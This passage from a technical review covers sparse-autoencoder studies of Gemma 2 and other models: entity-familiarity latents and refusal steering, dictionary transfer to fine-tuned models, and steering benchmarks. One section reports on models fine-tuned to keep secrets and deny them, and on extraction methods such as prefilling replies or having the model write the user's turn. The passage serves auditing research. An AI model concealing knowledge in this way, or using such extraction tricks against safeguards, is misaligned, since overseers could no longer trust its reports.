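A latent that works only for players might be about basketball, so Ferrando and colleagues chose the latent whose worst score across the four types *t* was highest:

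$$\text{unknown-entity latent} = \arg\max_j\ \min_t\ s_{j,t}$$

Suppose the latent in the example also scores 0.45 for movies, 0.40 for cities and 0.55 for songs. Its lowest score is 0.40, so it ranks above a latent that scores 0.90 for players but only 0.10 for cities. The search covered every layer and left out latents that fire on more than 2% of ordinary tokens. In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, the best scores rose until about layer 9 and then levelled off.

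Small changes in a name changed which latent fired. The known-entity latent fired on "12 Angry Men" and "Michael Jordan", while the unknown-entity latent fired on "20 Angry Men" and "Michael Joordan". On 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, Gemma 2 2B's unknown-entity latent fired 53% of the time and its known-entity latent 6% of the time.

Unfamiliar names tend to consist of improbable tokens, so the latents might respond to surprising text in general. Ferrando and colleagues checked this on web pages by comparing each latent's value with the probability the model assigned to the token. The correlation was 0.07 for the known-entity latent and zero for the unknown-entity latent.

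### Steering the chat model

Ferrando and colleagues found these latents in the base model, but only the chat version of Gemma 2 learned to decline questions it can't answer. To test whether the latents affect that behaviour, they added α times a latent's decoder direction *d* to the chat model's activations at the last token of the name and at the tokens that close the user's message. They set α between 400 and 550, which made the added vector about twice as long as the original activation.

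Steering with the unknown-entity latent made Gemma 2 2B decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown names. It could also make the model decline a question about a famous basketball player. Steering with the known-entity latent reduced refusals only slightly, although in one example it led the model to invent details about a nonexistent player, Wilson Brown.

The effect did not grow smoothly with α. Without steering, the model gave Berlin as the birthplace of Leo Barnhorst, a player unknown to it. At α = 200 it generated a statement that it had no access to such information, at 500 it described him as a professional soccer player, and at 1,200 it generated an apology that began with a fragment of an unrelated word.

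Ferrando and colleagues also removed the unknown-entity direction from every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream, so that no component could write along it. Refusals fell sharply. They took this to mean that the direction is crucial to refusal, and suggested that chat training had repurposed a mechanism already present in the base model. They used ten random latents as a control for steering, but reported no similar control for removing the direction.

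### What the later attention heads read

To answer a question about a player, Gemma 2 first gathers the parts of the player's name at the name's last token. Attention heads in later layers then copy the player's attributes from that token to the end of the prompt. Ferrando and colleagues confirmed this sequence by patching. One of these heads, 20.3, extracts "NBA" and "basketball" from the name Kawhi Leonard.

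The attention heads that carry a name's attributes to the end of the prompt paid more attention to known names than to unknown ones. Steering with the unknown-entity latent reduced their attention to a name even when the model knew it, and steering with the known-entity latent increased it. This suggests how the latents might cause the model to decline to answer. If the heads don't attend to the name, its attributes don't reach the end of the prompt.

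In Gemma 2 2B, the known-entity latent increased attention significantly more than each of ten random latents did, and the unknown-entity latent reduced it significantly more than nine of them did. The evidence was weaker in the 9B model, where the top unknown-entity latent passed only one of the ten comparisons, though the second-ranked one passed nine.

Ferrando and colleagues repeated the work on Llama 3.1 8B with the Llama Scope dictionaries. Again, the latents that best separated known from unknown names were in the middle layers. Adding the unknown-entity latent's direction raised refusals, and deleting it lowered them. Steering with the known-entity latent did not reduce refusals.

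In the same paper, Ferrando and colleagues also looked for latents that predict wrong answers. Gemma Scope has no dictionaries for the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, so they used one that Bloom had released separately for Gemma 2B IT, a first-generation model with 18 layers. Its best latent fired on text about undisclosed information, such as an unexplained fire, and distinguished wrong answers from right ones with an AUC of 0.73. They found similar latents in the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The 0.73 is for the first-generation model, though it is easy to mistake for a result about Gemma 2 2B.

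### The same latents at their natural values

In an October 2026 audit, *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) used the same dictionaries, names and labels to test whether the chat model depends on the original pair of latents in Gemma 2 2B without steering. They give the addresses as L13/7957 for known names and L15/11898 for unknown ones. The second address is also easy to look up wrongly, because "layer 15" here means the input to that layer, which Gemma Scope files as the output of layer 14.

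Che and Li first confirmed the published evidence. On 800 names not used to choose the latents, L13/7957 separated known from unknown names with an AUC of 0.874, and L15/11898 did so with an AUC of 0.745. They then steered with L15/11898 at α = 400 on 400 questions about unknown names. Abstention, their term for declining to answer for lack of knowledge, rose from 33.0% to 79.0%, an increase of 46.0 percentage points (95% interval 40.5 to 51.5).

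The original figure of nearly 100% was higher partly because of how the responses were scored. Ferrando and colleagues searched them for stock phrases, a method that would have put the steered rate in the audit at 92.3%. Che and Li classified each response with a language model that they had checked against two human annotators, and did not count a response as an abstention if it still gave an answer.

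They also calculated that adding *d* once raises the latent's value by only 0.2825, because its encoder and decoder directions are not identical. Steering by adding *d* 400 times raises the value by 113, from a typical 4.8 to about 117.8. Without steering, the highest value on 400 questions was 31.7.

To separate the effect of the direction from the effect of the intervention's size, Che and Li set the latent to fixed values at the last token of the name and changed nothing else.

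| Value of L15/11898 at the name | Abstention on 400 questions about unknown names |
|---|---|
| Left alone | 37.0% |
| 15.5, near the top of its natural range | 38.5% |
| 117.8, the value that steering reaches | 49.0% |

The natural value raised abstention by 1.5 points (interval −1.2 to 4.2). The extreme value raised it by 10.5 points more than the natural value did (interval 6.4 to 14.6).

In the last row of the table, an extreme value at the name alone added 12 points, whereas the published steering, which ran from the name to the end of the prompt, had added 46 on a similar set of questions. Most of the published effect therefore seems to depend on changing the tokens after the name, even though Ferrando and colleagues had chosen the latent for what it does at the name.

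### Why a strong push can mislead

Steering can work without revealing a mechanism because it can change the model much more than the natural difference does. Between matched questions about known and unknown names, L15/11898 differs by 4.59 on average, which corresponds to a step of about 16 along *d*. Steering at α = 400 takes a step about 25 times as large. Suppose some later component responds to a direction almost unrelated to *d*, with a cosine similarity of 0.05. The natural difference changes that component's input by 16 × 0.05 = 0.8, while steering changes it by 400 × 0.05 = 20.

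If steering moves a latent much further than normal differences between names do, it might change the answer through a component that those differences hardly affect. The experiment would then show that the model is sensitive to the direction, but not that it ordinarily uses the direction to decide whether to answer. The same doubt applies less strongly to the attention tests. Ferrando and colleagues used α = 100 for the comparisons with random latents, which moves L15/11898 by about six times the natural difference.

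Che and Li tested the known-entity latent, L13/7957, by replacing the name in a question with another name for the same thing. The chat model answers "What genre is *Battlefield Play4Free*?" more reliably than the same question about "BFP4F". Across 500 such pairs, the common name raised accuracy by 11.2 points (7.6 to 14.8). Copying the whole residual stream from the question with the common name into the one with the rare name recovered 10.6 points (7.2 to 14.0), while copying only the latent's value changed accuracy by −0.2 (−2.0 to 1.6). The information that helps the model answer is present in the residual stream at that point, but this latent's value alone doesn't convey it.

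Che and Li ran a control to check whether small edits are too weak to affect Gemma. They found a refusal direction from prompts that differed only in an instruction to answer or to refuse. Setting this direction to its average value for refusals raised refusals by 29 points (18 to 39) on 100 new prompts. Setting a direction to a natural value can evidently change what Gemma does, although this edit was at the end of the prompt, closer to the answer than a name usually is.

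### Exchanging values between prompts

The main part of the audit asked how much of the difference in behaviour between known and unknown names a latent can account for. Che and Li paired each question about a known name, *c*<sub>0</sub>, with one of the same type about an unknown name, *c*<sub>1</sub>. *Z*<sub>0</sub> and *Z*<sub>1</sub> are the latent's natural values on the two prompts, and *Y*(*c*, *z*) is the model's behaviour on prompt *c* with the latent set to *z*. The natural contrast is the average difference without any edit:

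$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[Y(c_1, Z_1) - Y(c_0, Z_0)]$$

Installation copies the value from the unknown name to the known one, and removal copies it the other way:

$$\rho_{install} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[Y(c_0, Z_1) - Y(c_0, Z_0)]}{\Delta}, \qquad \rho_{remove} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[Y(c_1, Z_1) - Y(c_1, Z_0)]}{\Delta}$$

An installation value of 1 means the latent is enough to reproduce the whole difference in behaviour. A high removal value means the behaviour depends on the latent.

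Rescue starts with a different edit at an earlier layer that changes both the latent and the behaviour. The experimenter then restores only the latent and measures how much of the behaviour comes back:

$$\rho_{rescue} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[Y_{U+R} - Y_U]}{\mathbb{E}[Y(c_1, Z_1) - Y_U]}$$

*Y*<sub>U</sub> is the behaviour with the earlier edit alone, and *Y*<sub>U+R</sub> is the behaviour when the latent is also restored to its natural value. A high score indicates that the effect of the earlier edit passes through the latent.

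Gemma abstained on 45 of 148 questions about known names and on 86 of the 148 matched questions about unknown names, a difference of 41. Installing L15/11898's values from the unknown names turned 13 answers into abstentions and 8 abstentions into answers, a net increase of 5 abstentions. The installation score is therefore 5/41, or 0.12.

| What Che and Li exchanged | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
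|---|---|---|---|
| L15/11898, Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 (−0.10 to 0.34) | 0.07 (−0.12 to 0.29) | Not run |
| L13/7957, Gemma 2 2B | 0.05 (−0.15 to 0.24) | 0.20 (0.00 to 0.39) | Not run |
| Dense direction, Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 (0.12 to 0.42) | 0.61 (0.46 to 0.77) | 0.09 (0.00 to 0.23) |
| Dense direction, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 (0.84 to 0.95) | 0.07 (0.02 to 0.12) | 0.26 (0.12 to 0.40) |
| 147 agreement latents, Pythia-70M | 0.95 (0.92 to 0.97) | 0.95 (0.91 to 0.98) | 0.88 (0.81 to 0.93) |

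Che and Li conclude that the two published latents carry only a small fraction of the contrast. The point estimates support this, but with 148 pairs the intervals are wide. The data are compatible with neither latent having any effect. They are also compatible with L15/11898 transferring a third of the contrast, or with L13/7957 accounting for more than a third of it when removed. The test with fixed values gives a firmer result because it used 400 questions and compared each question with itself.

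Each dense direction is computed without a dictionary, as the difference between the average activation on known names and on unknown ones at the last token of the name. In Gemma, removing this difference cut abstentions on unknown names from 86 to 61, so an edit of natural size at that token can affect whether the model abstains. This makes the weak results for the single latents more informative, since the choice of token doesn't explain them.

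Llama showed the opposite pattern. Installing the direction raised abstention on known names from 120 of 400 to 280, close to the 299 for unknown names, but removing it from unknown names lowered abstention only to 287. This can happen if several components carry the same information, because installing one is enough to cause abstention and the others remain when one is removed. Later layers might also compensate for the removal. In Gemma, several components may have to act together, which would make removal effective and installation weak.

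The agreement latents are an example of a strong result. Earlier circuit research had linked them to the choice between singular and plural verbs in Pythia-70M, a very small model, and Che and Li tested them on new nouns. Comparing them with the Gemma latents isn't entirely fair to the Gemma latents, because it sets 147 agreement latents at six sites against one Gemma latent at one site. No single latent in the audit passed these tests.

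Even the agreement result depended on how Che and Li wrote the latent values into the model. A second method matched the requested values far more closely, but installation fell to 0.80 and rescue to 0.56. Later layers take the residual stream as input, not the latents' values, and the two methods changed the residual stream differently.

### Other latents and other models

Other studies from 2026 also found it easier to detect unfamiliar names than to control what a model does about them. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) studied the chat version of Gemma 2 2B using questions about invented places such as "Norlandia". From layer 5 onward, a probe perfectly separated the invented places from real ones. These invented names are easier to spot than unfamiliar names from Wikidata, though the model also distinguished obscure real names from common ones.

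Galeone and colleagues used a different Gemma Scope latent, 15356 at layer 22, which fired on 88% of the invented names and none of the real ones. Amplifying it by up to 50 times did not change how often the model declined. This doesn't contradict the steering result for L15/11898, but it shows that a latent can detect invented names very well without being useful for steering the model.

Galeone and colleagues also compared detection and refusal directions read from the model's output vocabulary and found a cosine similarity of only 0.12. The word lists behind the two directions share "I" and "The", which may account for some of this similarity. They warn that the cosine doesn't predict whether steering will work. Turning the detection direction 15° toward the refusal direction made the model decline 73% of questions with obviously invented names and 60% of those with more plausible invented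 names.

In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino (2026) looked for the same pattern in Qwen3.6-27B, a much larger model, with another dictionary. The best latent separated known from unknown names with an AUC of 0.814, not significantly different from an ordinary probe's 0.887. Steering with that latent did not improve the model's decisions about when to decline. Ablating 200 latents together was clearly harmful, raising wrong answers about known names from 62% to 77% and reducing correct answers from 8% to none. The 8% baseline is strangely low for names the model supposedly knows, so the test provides little evidence about normal question answering.

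Anthropic reported related features in Claude 3.5 Haiku in its 2025 paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. According to a review of that paper, Claude declines to answer by default, and features for known entities inhibit the refusal. If a name like Andrej Karpathy's is familiar enough to activate these features but the model lacks the relevant facts, it may invent an answer.

Gemma 2 only partly resembles Claude in how it handles known and unknown names. Without steering, it answered about two thirds of Che and Li's questions about unknown names, which doesn't look like refusal by default. Its known-entity latent also had a much weaker steering effect than its unknown-entity latent. Outside groups can't run Che and Li's tests on Claude because its weights are not public.

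Some researchers started from scratch without these latents. In *Where Confabulation Lives*, Ardoin, Cai and Wunder (2025) built their own dataset of unknown entities and extracted their own sparse directions. In *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026) trained probes on Pythia models to distinguish real names from synthetic ones. The signal was strongest just before the middle layers, much as in Gemma, but the models still gave specific answers about names they had never seen. Srinivas and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had probed whether a model had seen an entity in training. They don't cite Ferrando and colleagues, who had defined familiarity by whether the model answered correctly rather than by whether it had seen the entity in training.

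In *Hallucination Reduction with CASAL*, Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) train the effect of steering into a model's weights so that nobody has to intervene while it runs. They did take the earlier result as a premise, and their introduction cites Ferrando and colleagues for the claim that known and unknown information lie along separable directions. That claim could hold even if the model didn't use L15/11898.

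### What remains of the original claim

Ferrando and colleagues were right that Gemma 2 2B has latents that respond differently to known and unknown names of several types, and that steering the chat model strongly enough along one of them makes it decline to answer. Their larger claim, that chat training put this existing mechanism to use, has lost much of its support for the two latents they chose, because changing those latents by naturally occurring amounts at the name has little or no measurable effect on abstention.

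The deletion experiment is the best remaining evidence that the unknown-entity latent causes refusals. Che and Li did not repeat it, but their refusal control gives a reason not to dismiss it. Setting the refusal direction to zero at one token lowered refusals by 5 points, while ablating it at every layer and token lowered them by 45. The unknown-entity direction might likewise affect refusals across the whole model even if its value at the name does not. But deleting a direction everywhere also removes anything other features write along it, so the drop in refusals can't show that the latent was responsible.

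Gemma may still represent familiarity at the last token of a name and use it to decide whether to answer. Removing the dense direction there eliminated 61% of the contrast, far more than removing either published latent did. Each latent may capture only part of that representation. For example, L15/11898 did not fire on nearly half of the songs released after Gemma's training data ended.

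## Fine-tuned versions of Gemma 2: hidden words and unwanted lessons

Ferrando and colleagues found their entity latents with dictionaries for the base version of Gemma 2, then used them to steer the chat version. This makes sense only if latents still work after fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a new task or style. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights but not the dictionary.

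A dictionary trained on the base model might still work after fine-tuning for two reasons. Fine-tuning may barely change the activations, or it may change them a good deal but only by recombining directions already in the dictionary. For example, if the base model represents a request as 5 times one decoder direction plus 2 times another, and the chat model only replaces the second direction with a third, the same dictionary reconstructs both. It would fail if fine-tuning created a direction that the base model never used.

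### Base dictionaries on altered models

*Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) credits Kissane and others with showing in 2024 that dictionaries trained on a base model transfer well to its chat version. For Mistral 7B and a small Qwen model, a base dictionary preserved the chat model's predictions about as well as a dictionary trained on the chat model. But base dictionaries could not reconstruct the small share of activations with extreme lengths, many of them at the start of a text. They also failed on the first-generation Gemma 2B, whose weights had changed unusually much in chat training.

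Dictionaries trained on base models transferred better to chat models in Gemma 2 than in its predecessor. On the 9B chat model, the base dictionaries of Lieberum and colleagues did nearly as well as chat ones, though the gap in unexplained variance was wider on the model's own responses than on users' prompts. For the 2B model, *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports that one Gemma Scope dictionary raised the loss by 0.863 in the base version and 0.886 in the chat version. The paper presents this similarity as evidence of transfer, but both increases are large compared with the roughly 0.27 that Bloom's worst dictionary for GPT-2 small added to that model's loss. The Gemma Scope dictionary therefore seems to transfer mainly in the sense that it reconstructs both models' activations about equally poorly.

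Other ways of changing a model's weights also leave dictionaries usable. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) applied Google DeepMind's dictionaries to models after pruning, which sets some weights to zero. With the pruning method Wanda, the unexplained variance in Gemma 2 rose only from 0.267 to 0.283 at 30% pruning. Removing the smallest weights instead raised it to 0.369. *SAEPO* (2026) found that 94.3% to 97.1% of the 1,000 most frequently active latents in Qwen3 1.7B were still among the top 1,000 after reinforcement learning on mathematics and code.

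### Old latents on new occasions

To find out which of the two reasons explains the transfer, Galichin and colleagues trained their own dictionaries on base versions of Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 and tested them in stages. Switching from ordinary text to chat text raised the unexplained variance by about 5%, and switching from the base model to the chat model added another 2% to 3%, so unfamiliar text accounted for more of the increase than fine-tuning did.

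They then picked out tokens on which the base and chat activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, which made up 13% to 17% of tokens, depending on depth. On these tokens, the squared error of the dictionaries' reconstruction was only 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared distance between the two models' activations, which is evidence that transfer does not rely on the activations being nearly the same. Of the latents active in either model, 10% to 50% were active in both. If each model had 100 active latents, 18 to 67 of them would be shared.

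Tokens chosen for being different should have low overlap anyway, so low overlap isn't strong evidence on its own. The reconstruction error is more informative, and suggests that the chat model often represents its changed state with directions the base model already had, which Galichin and colleagues call feature drift.

The researchers also ran a causal test on refusal. In the middle of Gemma 2 2B, they took the 64 latents that fired most selectively on harmful requests in the chat model and fitted a weighted sum of their decoder directions to a known refusal direction. The fit was mediocre, with a cosine similarity of 0.51, but removing the fitted direction reduced the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, as much as removing the known direction did. The 64 latents chosen in the same way from the base model included only five of the first set, and a direction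 fitted from them had much less effect. The base dictionary evidently contains latents useful for describing refusal, but selecting latents by their activity in the base model would have missed most of them.

### Twenty models with a secret word

A model fine-tuned to hide something is a harder test, because the researcher knows what the latents should reveal. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues fine-tuned the chat version of Gemma 2 9B to play the word game Taboo. Each of the 20 resulting models gives hints about one secret word, such as "smile" or "gold", and never confirms it, even if the user guesses right. The word doesn't appear in the training conversations, so the model has to infer it from the hints.

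They ran a Gemma Scope dictionary with about 16,000 latents at layer 32 while each model gave hints, and ranked the latents by their average value over the response. They compared this with the logit lens, which applies the model's output vocabulary to an intermediate layer to show which tokens the model would predict if it stopped there. They tested each method on ten prompts per model and counted a pass if it found the hidden word at least once.

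| Method | Models whose word it found |
|---|---|
| Asking directly | 0% |
| Starting the reply with a phrase like "My secret word is" | 15% |
| The same after three rounds of hints | 70% |
| Giving the hints to another language model | 95% |
| Logit lens, top guess | 35% |
| Dictionary, top latent | 35% |
| Logit lens, top five | 75% |
| Dictionary, top five | 55% |

The best method worked without access to the model's internals. Cywiński and colleagues reasonably play this down, because the outputs of a model with a hidden objective wouldn't contain hints about it. But the comparison also favors the dictionary, because before scoring they had searched by hand for the latent that best matched each secret word, such as 9936 for "smile" and 846 for "gold". The dictionary passed if that latent ranked high enough. Someone who didn't know the secret word would still have had to work out what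 latent 9936 meant, whereas the logit lens produces a word.

### Traces of the training data

These models may also have been too easy to interpret. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared fine-tuned models with their originals on the first five tokens of web text unrelated to the fine-tuning. They averaged the difference between the two models' activations and translated it into tokens. These tokens often revealed the subject of the fine-tuning. For a model trained on false facts about baking, they included "Culinary". An AI agent given these results was more than twice as good at identifying the broad purpose of the fine-tuning as agents that could only chat with the models.

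Six of the 33 models that Minder and colleagues tested were Taboo models trained by Cywiński's group. Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting, because a model trained only on examples about one thing can represent that thing all the time. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the effect, though the model sometimes learned what was intended less well.

For *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), Cywiński's group then changed its procedure, adding ten times as much unrelated chat data as secret-keeping data. They reported that in an earlier draft, without this mixture, methods that read activations had looked unrealistically effective on Taboo.

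### An auditor with extra evidence

The October paper kept three Taboo words ("gold", "moon" and "flag") and added two other kinds of secret. For the first, it used two models, also based on Gemma 2 9B. One consistently answers as if the user were a woman and the other as if the user were a man, but both deny knowing the user's gender. For the second, it used a model based on Llama 3.3 70B that follows instructions hidden in the prompt in Base64, a simple text encoding, and won't reveal them. The paper used Gemma Scope only for the Taboo and gender models. The Llama model needed a dictionary from Goodfire, which was available for a single layer.

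This time a small language model had to make the guess. The auditor, Gemma 3 4B for the Gemma-based models, knew what sort of secret to look for and saw one prompt with its response. Depending on the method under test, it also received extra evidence. For the dictionary method, Cywiński and colleagues ranked latents by

$$\text{score}(f) = \bar{a}_f \cdot \log\frac{1}{d_f}$$

where *ā*<sub>f</sub> is the latent's average value at chosen tokens and *d*<sub>f</sub> is the share of all tokens on which it fires. Suppose one latent averages 10 and fires on a tenth of all tokens, while another averages 4 and fires on one token in 10,000. With natural logarithms, the first scores 10 × 2.3 = 23 and the second 4 × 9.2 = 37, so the rarer latent wins.

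The auditor received either the labels of the top latents (50 for Taboo, 200 for gender) or the tokens closest to those latents' directions. Labels and firing rates for the Gemma models came from Neuronpedia. The table gives the auditor's accuracy in percent on ordinary requests and on direct attempts to extract the secret. Guessing would get the gender right half the time.

| Extra evidence | Word, ordinary | Gender, ordinary | Word, direct | Gender, direct |
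|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.1 | 51.8 | 1.1 | 50.5 |
| Logit lens tokens | 84.0 | 68.2 | 4.1 | 66.2 |
| Tokens closest to the activation | 85.1 | 55.7 | 2.8 | 57.9 |
| Dictionary, labels | 62.4 | 85.4 | 1.4 | 87.0 |
| Dictionary, tokens | 84.7 | 57.6 | 2.9 | 60.7 |
| Reply started for the model | – | – | 4.3 | 95.5 |
| Model writes the user's turn | – | – | 7.2 | 97.7 |

The last two methods need no access to activations. In one, the auditor's side writes the opening of the model's answer and lets the model finish it. In the other, the model continues a message from the user, perhaps because it learned secrecy only for its own role. They did best on all three kinds of secret, and reached about 96% on the encoded instruction, where labels from the dictionary scored 26% and tokens 42%. (The score there is similarity to the true instruction.)

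Almost no method recovered the Taboo word when the prompt demanded it directly. Cywiński and colleagues point out that a model can refuse such a demand without representing the word internally, so its activations may not reveal it. They also found that fine-tuning had suppressed the English word, and that asking for it in another language helped considerably.

The dictionary does best on gender. Its labels beat the logit lens by about 17 to 21 points, probably because "the user is a woman" is a broad idea that many labels can express but that may not correspond to any single token. Cywiński and colleagues conclude that tokens are generally more useful to the auditor than labels, but gender is a clear exception. When they took the labels from the original chat model's activations instead, the auditor scored exactly 50%, so the fine-tuned model's labels carried information that fine-tuning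 had added, even though the dictionary came from the base model. This is better evidence of transfer than a low reconstruction error, because it shows that the labels still help the auditor.

Cywiński and colleagues took activations at words like "my" and "I", where they expected a model to represent the user's gender. An auditor with no idea what the secret concerned would not have this help in deciding where to look.

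### Removing a concept while the model learns

A fine-tuned model can also pick up a rule that nobody meant to teach. If the right answer in every training question happens to refer to a woman, the model may learn to choose women instead of learning the subject. The usual remedy is better data. Casademunt and colleagues (2025) proposed concept ablation fine-tuning, which leaves the data alone and deletes unwanted directions from the activations throughout training:

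$$x' = x - VV^{\top}x$$

The columns of *V* are perpendicular unit vectors that span the unwanted directions. In the toy case from the first section, deleting the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) from (3.1, 5.0, 1.7) leaves about (−0.42, 0.31, 1.7). Later layers get no information from the deleted direction, so training doesn't push the model to rely on it there.

Experiments on Gemma 2 2B used latents from Gemma Scope and multiple-choice questions with a misleading pattern in the training data. The best-known result came from larger Qwen and Mistral models and did not use Gemma Scope. When trained to write insecure code, those models also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. Ablating chosen concepts during training cut such answers about tenfold without harming performance on the coding task. Someone has to recognise the unwanted concept from a latent or another direction, so a misleading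 label could lead them to remove the wrong thing.

### What fine-tuning changed in Gemma 3

In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned separate copies of the chat version of Gemma 3 1B on logical inference, school mathematics, refusal of harmful requests, and calls to software tools. Chopra then used Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries to measure how each copy differed from the original on the same text.

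Fine-tuning barely changed the direction of the activations, whose cosine similarity to the originals was at least 0.96 at all three layers tested. The similarity between the two lists of latent values was much lower, down to 0.557 at layer 22 after training on logical inference. Chopra interprets this as a divergence that isn't visible in the raw activations.

Some of the drop may come from the dictionary. A cosine of 0.96 corresponds to a turn of about 16°. If two latents cover neighbouring stretches of a curve, as the weekday latents do, a turn of that size could switch one off and the other on, and the similarity of their values would fall to zero. Chopra doesn't report a comparison with random changes of the same size, which would be needed to tell whether fine-tuning does anything special to the latents. The drop doesn't contradict *SAEPO*'s figure of over 94%, because a latent can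 remain among the most frequent in a large body of text while firing on different tokens.

Chopra's most striking claim is that safety training mostly affects early layers. The claim is based on the number of "flipped" latents, those that switch on or off when the original activations move along the main directions of change. Safety training flipped 30 latents at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22, a ratio of 3, while the ratio for the other tasks never exceeded 1. But the analysis kept the ten most frequently flipped latents for each unusually disruptive direction. Layer 7 had three such directions and layer 22 had one, so the ratio reflects only the number of directions. Contrary to the claim, latent similarity after safety training was 0.898 at layer 7 and 0.707 at layer 22, so the later layer had changed more.

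The finding that fine-tuning disturbs unrelated latents is also weaker than it sounds. GPT-5.4 mini sorted the flipped latents into seven categories from their Neuronpedia labels. At layer 22, "code" was the largest category for both mathematics and logical inference, but it contained only five of 20 latents for mathematics and four of 10 for logical inference. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) found a more orderly pattern in Qwen2.5 7B, where fine-tuning on mathematics mainly shifted a small set of latents. The paper then tested those latents by setting them to zero and measuring mathematical accuracy.

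### Where the latents came from

None of these studies began with a latent that another group had identified. Galichin and colleagues ranked latents afresh for their own question, as did Chopra, and Casademunt and colleagues chose directions for each task. Both Chopra and Cywiński's group relied on Neuronpedia's machine-written labels, which are available for any latent, whether or not anyone has studied it.

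Cywiński's group built on its own models and on the finding by Minder and colleagues that such models were too easy to read. If that finding had been wrong, the group would have had little reason to retrain them. But it did not reuse the latents it had already identified. The May paper lists one or two latents for each of its 20 words, including all three words in the October paper, though it omits the L0 needed to identify them in Gemma Scope. The October paper used the same layer but ranked the whole dictionary again.

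## Steering and probing Gemma 2: the contest with simpler methods

When Cywiński's group tried to extract secrets from fine-tuned models, the methods that did best needed no dictionary. Researchers, mostly using Gemma Scope, had been arguing since early 2025 about whether such methods do better in general. The argument is about using latents to change what a model writes and to detect properties from its activations. Each use has an obvious alternative. A user who wants a chat model to write about baseball can ask it to, and a researcher with some labelled examples can train a probe to detect text about baseball.

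### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared a dozen steering methods on the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The concepts came from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope latents, most of which GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4o mini had written. The study sampled 500 labels for each of four layers, 10 and 20 in the 2B model and 20 and 31 in the 9B model. The SAE method had to steer with the latent that carried the label, while the other methods worked from the label's text.

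Several of these methods learn from examples. For each concept, GPT-4o mini wrote 72 responses that expressed it, and another 72 that did not were taken from Gemma's ordinary responses to other instructions. This cost less than one cent per concept. The simplest method, difference-in-means, steers with the difference between the average activations on the two sets, a direction like the dense ones in Che and Li's audit.

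In the steering task, Gemma answered ten everyday instructions per concept at 14 steering strengths. Wu and colleagues used five of the instructions to pick the best strength and scored the other five. A judge, again GPT-4o mini, gave each response 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept (*c*), following the instruction (*i*) and being fluent (*f*). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

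The overall score is zero if any of the three scores is zero. A fluent essay on baseball in answer to a tax question gets 2, 0 and 2, for an overall score of 0. If the essay also made some attempt at the tax question, it would get 2, 1 and 2, for an overall score of 1.5.

| Method | Detection (AUC, average) | Steering, 2B layer 10 | 2B layer 20 | 9B layer 20 | 9B layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
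| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | – | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.099 |
| Latent with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Latent chosen using the examples | 0.917 | 0.166 | 0.132 | 0.186 | 0.143 |

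LoRA trains small add-on matrices and leaves the model's original weights unchanged. ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues' own method, learns a single direction for both detection and steering.

Steering with latents averaged 0.165, and prompting averaged 0.894. The lowest score above zero is 1, which a response gets by scoring 1 on each of the three criteria, so an average of 0.165 means that at least five in six responses scored zero on at least one criterion. Latents still steered better than a linear probe's direction, even though the probe was among the best detectors.

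The last row of the table supports the same conclusion. When Wu and colleagues used the labelled examples to find the latent that best detected each concept, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering did not improve. A classifier that only counted words scored 0.914 on the same detection task, so the task doesn't require much understanding of the text.

The design puts latents at a disadvantage because a wrong label gives the SAE method the wrong latent for the concept but doesn't affect a prompt or a set of examples based on the label's words. The steering scores therefore measure the latents and Neuronpedia's labels together. Wu and colleagues acknowledged that the labels tend to describe individual tokens and miss more abstract concepts, and that this partly explains the low scores.

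### Latents that detect and latents that produce

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, blamed poor steering results on the choice of latents. A label describes the text on which a latent fires, which may differ from the text that the latent makes the model write. They defined one score for a latent's effect on the output and another for the input it fires on. Both scores use the logit lens to find the 20 output tokens that the latent's decoder direction most promotes.

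The input score is the share of these promoted tokens among the tokens on which the latent fires most strongly:

$$S_{in} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in \ell\}|}{|T|}$$

*T* is the set of tokens with the strongest activation in up to 100 sentences from Neuronpedia, and ℓ is the list of 20.

For the output score, Arad and colleagues gave the model the words "In my experience," and strongly amplified the latent. They then looked up the token from the list that the model now ranked highest as its next word, and calculated

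$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p, \qquad S_{out} = P_{steered} - P_{unsteered}$$

where *r* is the token's rank, *p* is its probability and |*V*| is the size of the vocabulary. Gemma 2's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens. If the token is in tenth place with a probability of 0.05, *P* is (1 − 10/256,000) × 0.05, or almost exactly 0.05. The rank hardly matters unless it is in the tens of thousands, so the output score is close to the probability of the likeliest token on the list.

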